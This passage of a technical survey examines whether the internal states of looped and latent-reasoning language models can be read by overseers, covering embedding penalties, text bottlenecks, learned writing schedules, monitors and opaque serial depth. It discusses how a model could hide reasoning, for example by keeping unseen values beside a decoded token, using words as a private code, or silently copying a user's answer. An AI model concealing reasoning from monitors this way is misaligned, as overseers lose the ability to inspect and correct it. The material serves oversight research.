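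Zhao and colleagues withhold the question from SELR's decoder, so the decoder can't ignore the thoughts and solve a problem it can see. They describe the thoughts as a bottleneck that must carry all the context the solution requires. But the thoughts could still carry the question itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts from internal vectors, then gave another model only the reconstructed text. Its answers were again right about 64% of the time on average. When the reconstruction used a single vector instead of vectors from the whole prompt, the best such pipeline was right about 30% of the time, so a narrower bottleneck does help. But those vectors came from models that no one had trained to preserve the prompt for a reader. SELR's reconstruction loss rewards a model for preserving the question whenever the decoder can turn the question's numbers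 into the reference steps.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's final answer on a set of questions about images. In their best version, this consistency score averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as evidence that the text is faithful to the model's reasoning. However, a decoder that solved every problem correctly by itself would produce the same pattern, because its reasoning would agree with the right answers and disagree with the wrong ones.

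*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model whose decoded thoughts contain every reference intermediate result, in order, on about half of the questions, more often than any method it was compared with. A decoder could also produce these results by redoing the arithmetic, so the paper tests whether the decoded text and the answer change together when a number in the problem is changed.

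## Keeping latent states close to token embeddings

A decoder that can do arithmetic may add reasoning that isn't in the state. A developer can avoid this by using a decoder too simple to reason, such as a lookup that finds the token embedding closest to a state. The lookup will return a meaningful word only if training keeps the states near token embeddings.

Keeping states close to token embeddings also constrains the parts of a state that have no effect on the language head's output, where model B stored its 18 and 16. Distance from an embedding counts every direction equally, so content stored in those parts increases it.

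### From a penalty to a single token

The mildest constraint adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. With $E_v$ for the embedding of token $v$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_v \big\lVert h^{(t)} - E_v \big\rVert^2 .$$

For each state, the gradient of the squared distance is $2(h - E_{v^*})$, where $v^*$ is the nearest token, so training pulls the state straight toward that token's embedding. The next iteration still receives $h$ itself, including whatever deviation remains. (The penalty on a state's length that Sharma and Vu used controls only its scale, not its meaning.)

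A stronger constraint replaces the state with a mixture of embeddings, weighted by the probabilities from the language head:

$$\Phi(h) = \sum_v p_v(h)\,E_v, \qquad p(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh/\tau).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the weights spread. *Soft Thinking* (2025) feeds such mixtures to ordinary models in place of written chain-of-thought tokens, without extra training.

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the mixture stays within the region that the embeddings enclose. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) instead allows any linear combination of embeddings. With 100,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, linear combinations can normally produce every possible vector. This rule alone therefore meaningfully restricts the mixture only if the embeddings lie mostly along a few directions, as the paper found in several models.

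The strictest constraint replaces the state with a single vector, either the embedding of the top token or the nearest entry in a learned list of codes $c_1, \dots, c_K$:

$$\hat h = c_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert h - c_k \rVert .$$

A small change in $h$ usually doesn't change the choice, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers typically get around this by using $\hat h$ in the forward computation and passing the gradient back as if $h$ had not been replaced.

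### How much a constrained state can carry

A state that must equal one of 100,000 token embeddings carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. An unconstrained state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has $2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768$ bits, nearly 2,000 times as many.

Not all of those bits are usable, because rounding and the model's own imprecision blur the numbers. Information theory puts the capacity of $d$ noisy numbers at

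$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{S}{N}\Big) \text{ bits},$$

where $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose the noise is 1% as long as a typical embedding. The table shows how much a state can carry when a penalty limits its deviation from the nearest embedding.

| State | Length of the deviation, relative to the embedding | $S/N$ | Most the state can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
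| Free | no limit; the whole state carries content | 10,000 | about 13,600 bits |
| Loosely penalized | 10% | 100 | about 6,800 bits |
| Tightly penalized | 1% | 1 | about 1,000 bits |
| Exactly one token | 0 | 0 | about 17 bits |

Reducing the deviation to a tenth of the embedding's length only halves the capacity. The state would still be almost identical to the word's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.995 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles). The capacity figures are upper limits that assume a perfect code, and trained models surely use far less. Still, a penalty can make the lookup succeed without closing the hidden channel.

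The capacity of a mixture depends on how uncertain the head is. A mixture of two tokens, with weights rounded to the nearest percent, can take about 39 bits' worth of different values. More generally, the mixture responds to small changes in the state according to

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_v p_v\,(E_v - \Phi)(E_v - \Phi)^{\top}$$

when the head and the input share one embedding matrix. This is the covariance of the embeddings under the head's probabilities. If one token has nearly all the probability, the covariance is close to zero, and the mixture passes on little more than that token's identity. If the probability is spread over many tokens, much more gets through. An observer who records all the weights has everything the mixture contains, but may not be able to interpret it.

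These limits apply to one position after one iteration. A 20-token question with one token per position can still pass about 330 bits to the next iteration. So Model B could keep its 18 and 16, but only at separate positions, where a lookup would show both.

### Penalties in recurrent-depth models

No published experiment appears to have trained a recurrent-depth model with a penalty on the distance to the nearest token embedding. The closest is *LoopMTP*, whose target is a later token of the text:

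$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_i^{(t)},\ \mathrm{stopgrad}(W_{x_{i+t}})\big)\Big).$$

At position $i$, the second iteration's state should point toward the token two places ahead, the third's toward the token three places ahead, and so on.

In models with 260 million parameters, this loss improved performance. The gain was largest in mathematics, where extra iterations made the model worse without the alignment loss. The states also became easier to decode with the language head, and the target token's median rank at each iteration was up to 35.6 times better than in a model trained without the loss. Pulling states toward embeddings therefore need not reduce capability, at least when the pull is gentle. The weight on this loss was between 0.01 and 0.15, the first iteration had no target, and the final prediction used a learned combination of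 all the iterations.

A nearest-token penalty might behave differently, because the target would be whichever token embedding is closest to the state. A model could satisfy the penalty by keeping all its states near the same few tokens. Learned codes are prone to a similar collapse, and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* guards against it by initializing the codes from clusters of real data and adding random noise before selecting each code. A nearest-token penalty would probably need a similar safeguard.

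The choice between input and output embeddings also matters. *LoopMTP* uses separate matrices to embed input tokens and score output tokens, and it pulls states toward the output vectors. A state close to the output vector for "Paris" may not resemble the input vector that the model's layers receive when "Paris" appears in a prompt.

### DiscoLoop's two channels

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that a state can decode perfectly to a word and still be far from that word's embedding. They studied two-step questions. A model learns "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol" as separate facts, then has to name the wife of Alice's son without writing "Bob", the bridge between the facts.

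Fu and colleagues trained a looped model with two iterations on 10,000 facts about two separate groups of invented entities, A and B. They also trained it on 10,000 two-step questions about group A but none about group B. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about group A but only 8.3% about group B, although it had learned every individual fact.

After the first iteration, the language head gave the correct bridge a probability of 1.000 in both groups. But the state's cosine similarity with the bridge's embedding was only 0.33 in group A and 0.27 in group B. The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies in a given direction, so about 90% of the state's squared length lay in other directions. The head can still decode the state because the bridge's score only has to be higher than the other tokens' scores.

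Blending the top token's embedding into the state between iterations largely fixed the problem without retraining. With a weight of 0.1 on the embedding, accuracy on group B rose to 25.9%. With a weight of about 0.5, accuracy on both groups approached 100%.

DiscoLoop, released in July 2026, builds this step into the architecture. After every iteration except the last, it adds a normalized mixture to the state:

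$$\tilde h^{(t)} = h^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(\Phi(h^{(t)})\big).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is either fixed or set for each token by a learned gate. DiscoLoop came close to 100% on two-step questions about both groups. On three-step questions about group B, it reached roughly 65%, while the standard looped model stayed near zero. When the facts and questions were written in English, DiscoLoop reached about 95% on two-step questions about group B.

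Fu and colleagues also pretrained three 440-million-parameter models of Ouro's design on 20 billion tokens of text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain loop. Its training loss fell below the plain loop's after about 13 billion tokens, but the difference was at most about 0.01. To save computation, DiscoLoop's mixtures used only the 128 most likely tokens from a vocabulary of 129,280.

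The multi-step results depend on details of the setup. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested DiscoLoop on a similar task written as short sentences, and it never answered more than 1.2% of the questions about group B correctly. Zhang and Chen attribute this to the mixture added at the answer's position. The mixture contains the first iteration's prediction of the answer, so the second iteration can copy that prediction instead of learning to look up the second fact. When they removed the mixture at that position and used Fu and colleagues' original format, two runs scored 97% and 100%.

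Zhang and Chen's own looped design, Baton, puts the mixture in a separate slot that later positions can read. One version, trained only to predict answers, reached 98–100% accuracy on group B. When they instead filled the slot with the undecoded state, rescaled to the length of a typical embedding, accuracy stayed at or below 3%, even though that state still decoded to the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. In this task, putting a result in the form of a token embedding made it more useful to the model as well as easier to read.

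### What the readable channel reveals

DiscoLoop's language head computes the mixture from $h$, so reading the mixture reveals nothing beyond the head's probabilities. But the mixture gives the next iteration the word in a form it can use, which makes the word more likely to affect the computation.

But $h$ also passes to the next iteration. A DiscoLoop version of model B could put 17 in the mixture while keeping 18 and 16 in $h$ and computing from those. Editing the mixture wouldn't fully test for this, because $h$ may contain another copy of the 17.

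An observer who sees a gate value near zero can tell that little of the mixture gets through. But even a fully open gate doesn't guarantee that the mixture has much influence, because its length is fixed and it would barely change the direction of a state that had grown as long as those in Sharma and Vu's drifting models.

Fu and colleagues evaluated their pretrained model by its loss and benchmark scores, which don't show whether the tokens in its mixtures describe reasoning steps. The training loss doesn't require them to. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) uses a similar blend for continuous thoughts. In its analysis, the hidden state gets less weight the further it lies from the embeddings, but information can still pass through the continuous channel, as it can in Fu and colleagues' model.

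### Closing the continuous channel

PonderLM, which Fu and colleagues included in their pretraining comparison, passes only the mixture between iterations. It averaged 49.8%, which is 0.7 points below DiscoLoop and 0.5 above the plain loop. With one run per method, these differences are too small to rank the designs, but performance did not collapse without the continuous channel. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) lists PonderLM models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the approach isn't limited to small models. PonderLM may be the more useful design for oversight, because an observer can list everything that passes between iterations as a set of token weights.

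Restricting each state to a single token would probably hurt performance more. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* offers indirect evidence from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps and normally pass only sampled tokens from one step to the next. Adding a continuous path between steps cut the perplexity of the generated text by up to 61%. Part of that gain may come from avoiding the randomness of sampling, which wouldn't be an issue in a loop that always picked the top token.

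*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, from June 2026, tests discrete codes in a model that isn't looped. The researchers turned written solutions into images, compressed the images into vectors, and grouped the vectors into 10,000 codes. A language model then learned to write these codes before its answer, as if they were extra words in its vocabulary. Each code carries at most 13.3 bits. On GSM8K the model used an average of 6.5 codes per solution, or at most about 86 bits. The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

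| Test | Direct answer | Discrete codes | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.2% | 63.3% | 81.2% |
| GSM-Hard | 9.5% | 18.3% | 53.4% |
| SVAMP | 70.0% | 72.7% | 84.3% |
| MultiArith | 85.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| MATH-500 | 29.4% | 44.6% | 55.8% |

The codes fall well short of written reasoning on most of these tests, but discreteness may not be the main reason. On GSM8K, the model with codes scored 48.0% even before reinforcement learning, compared with 37.8% for the best continuous method in the comparison. The codes trail written reasoning by the most on GSM-Hard, where the numbers are large. Specifying a number such as 2,256,855 takes about 21 bits, more than one code can hold.

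These codes are discrete but aren't words, so an observer needs a separate decoder to translate them. In one GSM-Hard question, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and each year it produces 2,256,855 lemons that sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers that the tree makes money within one year. The decoded text gives the calculation 90 × $1.50 = $135 and omits the number of lemons. The paper calls this reconstruction noise, but an observer could not learn from the text how the model reached its answer.

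### Why a nearby word may not be the word the model uses

Fu and colleagues' blending experiment is good evidence that an embedding can keep its ordinary meaning inside a loop. Adding the bridge's embedding let the model find the right second fact, even though they had never trained it on blended states. The same layers process real words in the first iteration, so they have already learned how to use that embedding.

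A proximity penalty doesn't require the model to preserve this meaning. Suppose a model used "Paris" to stand for 17 and "Rome" for 34, and its later iterations had learned to use this code. Every state could lie exactly on a token embedding, making the penalty zero, but the decoded text would be useless. Sharing weights across iterations makes such a code harder to learn, because the same weights must also process "Paris" as the city when it appears in a prompt. A model that can distinguish its iterations could still treat the two cases differently, and *LoopMTP* supplies the iteration number as an input.

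Small deviations can also affect a layer's output more than their length suggests. Let the state be $E_{17} + \delta$, with $\delta$ a tenth as long as the embedding. A layer that multiplies the state by a matrix $A$ computes $AE_{17} + A\delta$. If $A$ shrinks the embedding tenfold and stretches $\delta$ tenfold, the deviation contributes ten times as much as the embedding, although a lookup on the state would still return 17.

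Mixtures are ambiguous in other ways. If the embeddings of numbers lie roughly in order, an equal mixture of 17 and 19 could be closest to 18, even if the head gave 18 a low probability. *Soft Thinking* interprets mixtures as several lines of reasoning explored in parallel, but *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) argues that a mixture of "(" and "{" represents only uncertainty about punctuation. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) says that a model can't process every point between its token embeddings equally well.

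Zhang and Chen's results show that even the correct embedding can lose its effect during training. When they trained Baton to predict every token instead of only the answer, accuracy on group B peaked at 78% on average and later fell to 49%. They repeated the experiment with two modified sets of training targets, for a total of 18 runs. At the end of 17 runs, the state that filled the slot still decoded to the correct bridge for at least 86% of the questions, and every model still recalled all the separate facts about group B. Writing the bridge's exact embedding into the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. An observer decoding the state would often have seen the correct bridge followed by a wrong answer. Accuracy fell only on group B, so testing the model on the kind of two-step question used in training would not have revealed the problem.

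## Making the model write out its state at intervals

A developer can also leave the states unconstrained for several iterations and then have the model write a note of what it has worked out so far. The note can be a whole sentence, so it can hold more than the single token that a strictly constrained state allows. How much an observer can learn from the note depends on what happens to the old state once the note is written.

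### Logging the text or computing from it

Let $D$ be a decoder that turns a latent state into text. In the simpler design, the developer logs the text and the loop carries on from the state:

$$y_t = D(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = R(e, s_t).$$

The model does not use $y_t$ to compute $s_{t+1}$, so deleting the log would not change any later state or the answer. Any looped model allows this kind of readout, because its output layers can turn the state at any iteration into a next-token distribution, as *LoopSpec* (2026) notes.

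In the other design, the model discards the old state and continues from the text:

$$y_t = D(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = R(e, \mathrm{emb}(y_t)).$$

The text is now a bottleneck. With a log, model B from the earlier example can print 17 and keep computing from 18 and 16. If the bottleneck passes on only "17", model B loses the 18 and 16 and has to continue from 17, unless it writes the other two numbers down.

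The model could also ignore the note and start over, since it still has access to the question through $e$. It may well be able to compute all of (9 + 8) × 2 − 4 in one interval. A bottleneck therefore makes a model depend on its notes only when the problem needs more computation than one interval allows. Even then, the model could write its notes in a private code, using "Paris" to mean 17, for example.

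### What the attention cache lets through

The second pair of equations leaves out attention. A transformer stores the keys and values its layers computed at earlier positions so that later positions can attend to them. This attention cache is computed from the model's internal vectors, which can hold more information than the text does. If model B works at one position, writes "17" at the next and discards its state, later positions can still attend to the first position and retrieve 18 and 16.

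Ordinary looped models have this leak. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) describes looped models that write each token at the same fixed maximum depth at every position. The next position receives only that token's embedding as input, but attention still reaches the vectors that produced the token. *LaTER* (2026) has an ordinary model take several latent steps before it reasons in words. It calls the switch to words "not a reset" because the cache from the latent steps carries over.

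A model can pass its recurrent state through text and still carry information forward outside that text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the question a few tokens at a time. After each chunk, a one-layer decoder writes a short thought or nothing. Another small network compresses the thought into a state, which the model adds to the next chunk's vectors. That state contains only information from the written thought, but the model can also attend to the internal vectors of earlier chunks when it processes later ones.

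On GSM8K, this model scored 42.2%, compared with 60.5% for written reasoning and 34.1% for direct answers, and it ran 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning. It was better than written reasoning at tracking a coin through a series of flips. After training on at most 10 flips, it was right 98.4% of the time on sequences of 10 to 100, compared with 12.4% for written reasoning.

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason in ordinary text, in chunks of at most 8,000 tokens. When a chunk is full, the system clears the cache and builds a new prompt from the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning, and roughly the last 4,000, which leaves room for about 4,000 new ones. The model encodes this prompt from scratch, so only text carries over from one chunk to the next. On math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this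 way matched or beat one that kept its full history of up to 24,000 tokens. For reasoning that averages over 90,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27.

A long text can hold more information than a free latent state, so it isn't a narrow bottleneck. At 16.6 bits per token, 4,000 tokens can hold about 66,000 bits, several times the 13,600 estimated earlier for the latent state, but an observer can read all of the text.

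### A strict bottleneck inside the loop

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a bottleneck between the iterations of a recurrent-depth model. The model is trained to compute every variable in a network of formulas, such as $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, modulo 23. After each iteration, it converts the state at every position into four discrete symbols, which represent the token's grammatical role, variable name, operation and numerical value. It then embeds those symbols as the input to the next iteration, which attends only to the new embeddings, so no continuous state from an earlier iteration survives.

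A training loss at iteration $t$ also requires the correct value for every variable that can be calculated in $t$ rounds. Altabaa and colleagues trained on networks of up to 32 variables and tested on up to 128, counting a network as solved only if every value was right. A model trained to write out its reasoning got worse quickly beyond about 40 variables. A looped model with the same step-by-step loss but continuous states stayed accurate on larger networks and declined more gradually. The version with discrete symbols did better still, and was nearly perfect at every size when they also corrupted some of its values during training so that it learned to correct mistakes.

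Altabaa and colleagues attribute the benefit of the symbols to rounding, which removes the noise that builds up in continuous states. The bottleneck improved both readability and capability. However, they knew in advance which symbols the task required, and ordinary language has no such list. None of the other experiments in this section tests a strict text bottleneck in a recurrent-depth model trained on ordinary language.

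### The cost in tokens and delay

Suppose a recurrent-depth model needs 64 iterations to work through a problem, and each takes 5 milliseconds. Without notes, this takes 0.32 seconds. Now suppose the model writes an 8-token note after every $k$ iterations and runs its loop four times for each token it writes. The total number of iterations is

$$64 + \frac{64}{k} \times 8 \times 4.$$

| Note after every | Notes | Tokens written | Total iterations | Delay if the model waits for each note |
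|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 iterations | 16 | 128 | 576 | 2.88 s |
| 8 iterations | 8 | 64 | 320 | 1.60 s |
| 16 iterations | 4 | 32 | 192 | 0.96 s |

If the model writes a note after every four iterations, it uses eight times as much computation on writing as on the problem. With a bottleneck, the model can't continue until each note is finished. Restarting from the question and the note adds little further delay, because the model can process all their tokens in parallel.

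If the text is only a log, a second copy of the model can write it while the first keeps computing. The total computation is the same, but the answer still arrives after 0.32 seconds, and the last note arrives 0.16 seconds later.

Longer intervals save less if the notes get longer. If a note covering 16 iterations needs four times as many tokens as one covering four, both schedules take 128 tokens and 2.88 seconds. A short note may also hold too little information to serve as a bottleneck, since 8 tokens carry at most about 133 bits.

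An actual model shows a similar trade-off. Piao and Park (2025), in *SpiralThinker*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to alternate between latent and written steps. A latent step consists of five or six vectors, which the full stack of layers refines over three to five passes. This makes it the closest of the alternating methods here to a recurrent-depth model. Piao and Park count one forward pass per written token, plus the passes that refine the latent steps:

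$$F = T_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{latent}} \times I_{\text{latent}}.$$

On GSM8K, the alternating model used $14.0 + 1.71 \times 5 \approx 22.5$ passes per question and scored 56.6%, while a model that wrote every step used 30.6 passes and scored 62.0%. On a set of logic puzzles, the alternating model wrote a quarter fewer tokens but used about as many passes (44.9 compared with 44.7), and it scored higher (99.4% compared with 97.6%).

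### Fixed and learned schedules

*SpiralThinker* uses a fixed schedule, so whether the model writes out a step depends on the step's position. For a question about how many dozen eggs Claire eats in four weeks if she has a three-egg omelet every morning, the model wrote only 21 × 4 = 84 before answering 7. It left out 3 × 7 = 21 and 84 / 12 = 7, though a reader can easily supply both.

With a fixed schedule, an observer knows when to expect text, and the model can't skip a note because of what the note would contain. But the schedule may interrupt a calculation or leave the model idling after it has finished. *LaTER* found that fixed numbers of latent steps were brittle. Its adaptive version starts writing when the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, crosses a threshold, or when the state decodes to an end marker. *SwiReasoning* (2025) switches between latent steps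 and text according to whether entropy is rising or falling, and caps the number of switches. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, also separates fixed schedules from adaptive ones.

VITAL, from November 2026, learns its schedule from examples. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, add a small gate to an ordinary language model that reasons with continuous thoughts. At each position, the gate computes the probability that the next step should be a written token:

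$$p_{\text{gate}} = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the model's final vector at that position, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probability is at least 0.5, the model writes a token and uses the token's embedding as the next input. Otherwise it uses $h$. Later steps can still attend to the earlier latent positions, so writing a token doesn't erase what came before it.

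Zhou and colleagues made the training examples from written solutions. They used LLMLingua-2, a model built to shorten prompts, to score the importance of each token. They then kept the top 20% of tokens in every reasoning step and replaced each run of other tokens with one latent step. In one example, a car has driven for 6 hours at 80 miles per hour, and the question is how much longer a 1,000-mile trip will take. The full solution is 80 × 6 = 480, 1000 − 480 = 520 and 520 / 80 = 6.5. The shortened version keeps only "× 6", "− 480" and "6.5".

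The loss adds two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss on the written tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}$ penalizes the gate for departing from the example's choice between writing and silence. Training begins with fully written solutions and converts one more step at each stage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes, can follow.

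The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, average reasoning length, counting both latent steps and written tokens. The first three rows are averages over GSM8K and three other sets of math word problems. The last row is an average over three sets of math problems and one set of science questions.

| Base model | Fully written | Best fully latent method | VITAL | VITAL with reinforcement learning |
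|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45.2% (25.9) | 38.7% (12.0) | 42.1% (9.6) | 42.4% (9.4) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.8% (24.3) | 46.7% (10.1) | 48.5% (9.1) | 49.1% (9.1) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% (24.0) | 52.0% (8.0) | 54.1% (8.3) | not tested |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.4% (311.8) | not tested | 41.6% (89.3) | 50.8% (96.2) |

On the word problems, VITAL recovers a third to a half of the accuracy that fully latent reasoning loses, at about the same length. Its lead over written reasoning in the last row comes entirely from the science questions, where it scored 71.6% compared with 57.6%. It was behind by 0.2 to 7 points on all three math sets. The written baseline was trained without reinforcement learning.

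Accuracy also depends on which tokens the model writes. In a separate test with Qwen3, accuracy was 65.4% when keeping the most important tokens, 64.1% with random tokens and 62.1% with the least important. The last figure is about the same as the 62.0% for Coconut's fully latent reasoning.

### Steps that a learned gate leaves unwritten

VITAL's gate learns to write the tokens that a prompt-shortening model considers important in a correct math solution. Nothing in its training indicates which steps an overseer would want to read. Reinforcement learning then adds the reward

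$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left[1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)\right],$$

where $T$ is the reasoning length. A latent step costs as much as a written token, but it can replace several of them, so the reward favors silence wherever silence doesn't lower accuracy. (Zhou and colleagues dropped the length term for Qwen3.)

Writing helps accuracy most where the latent computation is unreliable, as with a long multiplication, but an observer may care more about a step that is easy for the model. In the earlier prompt where the user is fairly sure the answer is 30, copying the 30 takes almost no computation, and writing "I'll go with the user's answer" wouldn't make the copy more accurate. Training a gate for accuracy and brevity therefore wouldn't reward it for writing that sentence. Using entropy to decide when to write has the same weakness, because entropy can be low at a step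 that an observer would object to and high at a harmless choice of words.

Some evidence suggests that further training moves reasoning out of the text. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using AI agents that decide when to switch between text and continuous thoughts. They rewarded correct answers, valid formatting and tool use, but not the choice of mode. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter agent still did a growing share of its reasoning in continuous thoughts.

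Zou and colleagues argue that the remaining text is enough for monitoring. On 560 math problems, their 8-billion-parameter agent wrote 302 tokens per problem, compared with 596 for a text-only agent. A weak monitor that saw only the text scored a correct attempt above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 77% when it read the text-only agent's output. But this test measures only how well the monitor can tell right answers from wrong ones. A monitor could do well on it without being able to detect that the agent had copied a hint or was pursuing another goal.

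Their agent's latent steps are also readable, because training pulls the vectors toward token embeddings and a lookup finds the nearest word. Normally this text is only a log. When Zou and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest token's embedding, rescaled to the vector's length, and fed that back instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.6% to 82.6% in the 8-billion-parameter agent and from 88.2% to 87.2% in the larger one. The other information in the vectors therefore added only one or two points here. A developer could get something close to a text bottleneck with little loss of accuracy, at least in a model whose states already lie near embeddings. Both this agent and VITAL use continuous thoughts, and neither paper tests its learned schedule on a recurrent-depth model.

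### Checking whether a state preserves the question

Where the model writes nothing, a developer might still want to know whether its state has lost a condition of the problem. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, from June 2026, test this by trying to recover the question from the latent thought. Their method, ReLAT, has an ordinary language model produce 16 vectors $\mathcal{E}$, each a mixture of token embeddings. The same model then tries to reconstruct the question $Q$ from them, with the loss

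$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(q_k \mid \mathcal{E}, q_{<k}).$$

ReLAT takes 16 training steps on each question, updating a small set of temporary weights. The model then answers with those weights, and ReLAT resets them before the next question.

With Qwen3-8B, ReLAT averaged 67.1% accuracy on five tests, compared with 50.9% for the unmodified model and 61.1% for a method that passes latent states along without a check. A variant that trains the model to predict the question without the latent vectors scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 63.3% for ReLAT. The repeated training increased the time per question on the 2024 AIME from 434 to 1,168 seconds.

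Yuan and colleagues say that successfully reconstructing the question from a state doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Nor does it show that the model has done any reasoning, since a state that merely stores the question would pass. They also argue that a state from which the question can't be recovered must have lost relevant information, which seems too strong. Once a model has made progress by reducing (9 + 8) × 2 − 4 to 34 − 4, the remaining calculation doesn't use the 9 or the 8, so a state without them has lost nothing relevant.

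ReLAT also generates its final answer from the original question rather than from the 16 vectors. The check improves the weights that produce the answer, but the answer need not depend on the vectors it checked. In a recurrent-depth model, a developer could instead check the states that the next iteration receives. This check would suit a carry loop better than a re-read loop like Huginn, because a re-read loop's state needn't contain the question.

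## Limiting the number of hidden iterations

A developer who can't be sure that a state's text is accurate can instead limit how much the model computes between written tokens. This requires no decoder or reference solutions. If the model runs out of hidden steps before it has solved a problem, it has to write something down and continue. The developer can set the limit before training begins, but has to decide what to count and how low to set the limit.

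### Measuring opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count elementary operations rather than layers, because designs differ in how much a layer does. They treat a model as a circuit of gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so the depths of operations that run in parallel are not added together. Summing $n$ numbers has a depth of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

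A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, sums four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. The output layer multiplies and sums, for a depth of 3.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

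$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C \text{ computes } f}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P).$$

The circuits $C$ may not be vastly larger than the model, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make every model count as shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum context length.

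Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a computation that avoids every point marked as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens. An ordinary transformer that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the opaque serial depth of a single pass, because every token interrupts the path. With $L$ layers of width $D$, this depth grows in proportion to $L(\log T + \log D)$. For a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, that expression is multiplied by the number of thoughts in the chain.

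### Which points count as readable

The length of the longest opaque path depends heavily on which points someone counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests, whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at that point, and whether training made the content imitate human text with little pressure in any other direction. They leave open whether a vector that the logit lens can decode would pass. For Ouro-2.6B, the longest opaque path is 48 layers if the end of every iteration counts as interpretable, and 192 if it doesn't.

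Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. In the paper that followed, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as readable only under these conditions:

- It produces tokens that got their meaning from pretraining on human-made material, which can include code and images.
- The developer hasn't extended the output to anything else, such as vectors or mixtures of embeddings.
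- Nobody has trained the model to treat the tokens as a code for another kind of data.
- No training gradient passes backward through the tokens.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a point's status, even if it makes the written reasoning illegible.

Under this rule, Ouro's language head on every iteration, LOTUS's step loss and DiscoLoop's mixtures all leave the depth unchanged, because each keeps a path through unreadable vectors alongside the readable output. The rule also excludes notes that a model writes and then computes from if training strongly optimizes them to encode the model's internal state, even though they consist of ordinary words.

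This strictness seems justified. Model B's state after its first iteration decodes to 17, but it also carries 18 and 16, which the decoding does not show. Treating that state as a readable point would end the count there despite the hidden values. The drawback is that developers get no credit under this measure for readability training, even though two looped models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much an observer can learn from their states.

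### The depth of existing looped models

For a looped model, Redwood Research multiplies the depth of one iteration by the number of iterations. For a standard transformer it gives the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx N\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\big),$$

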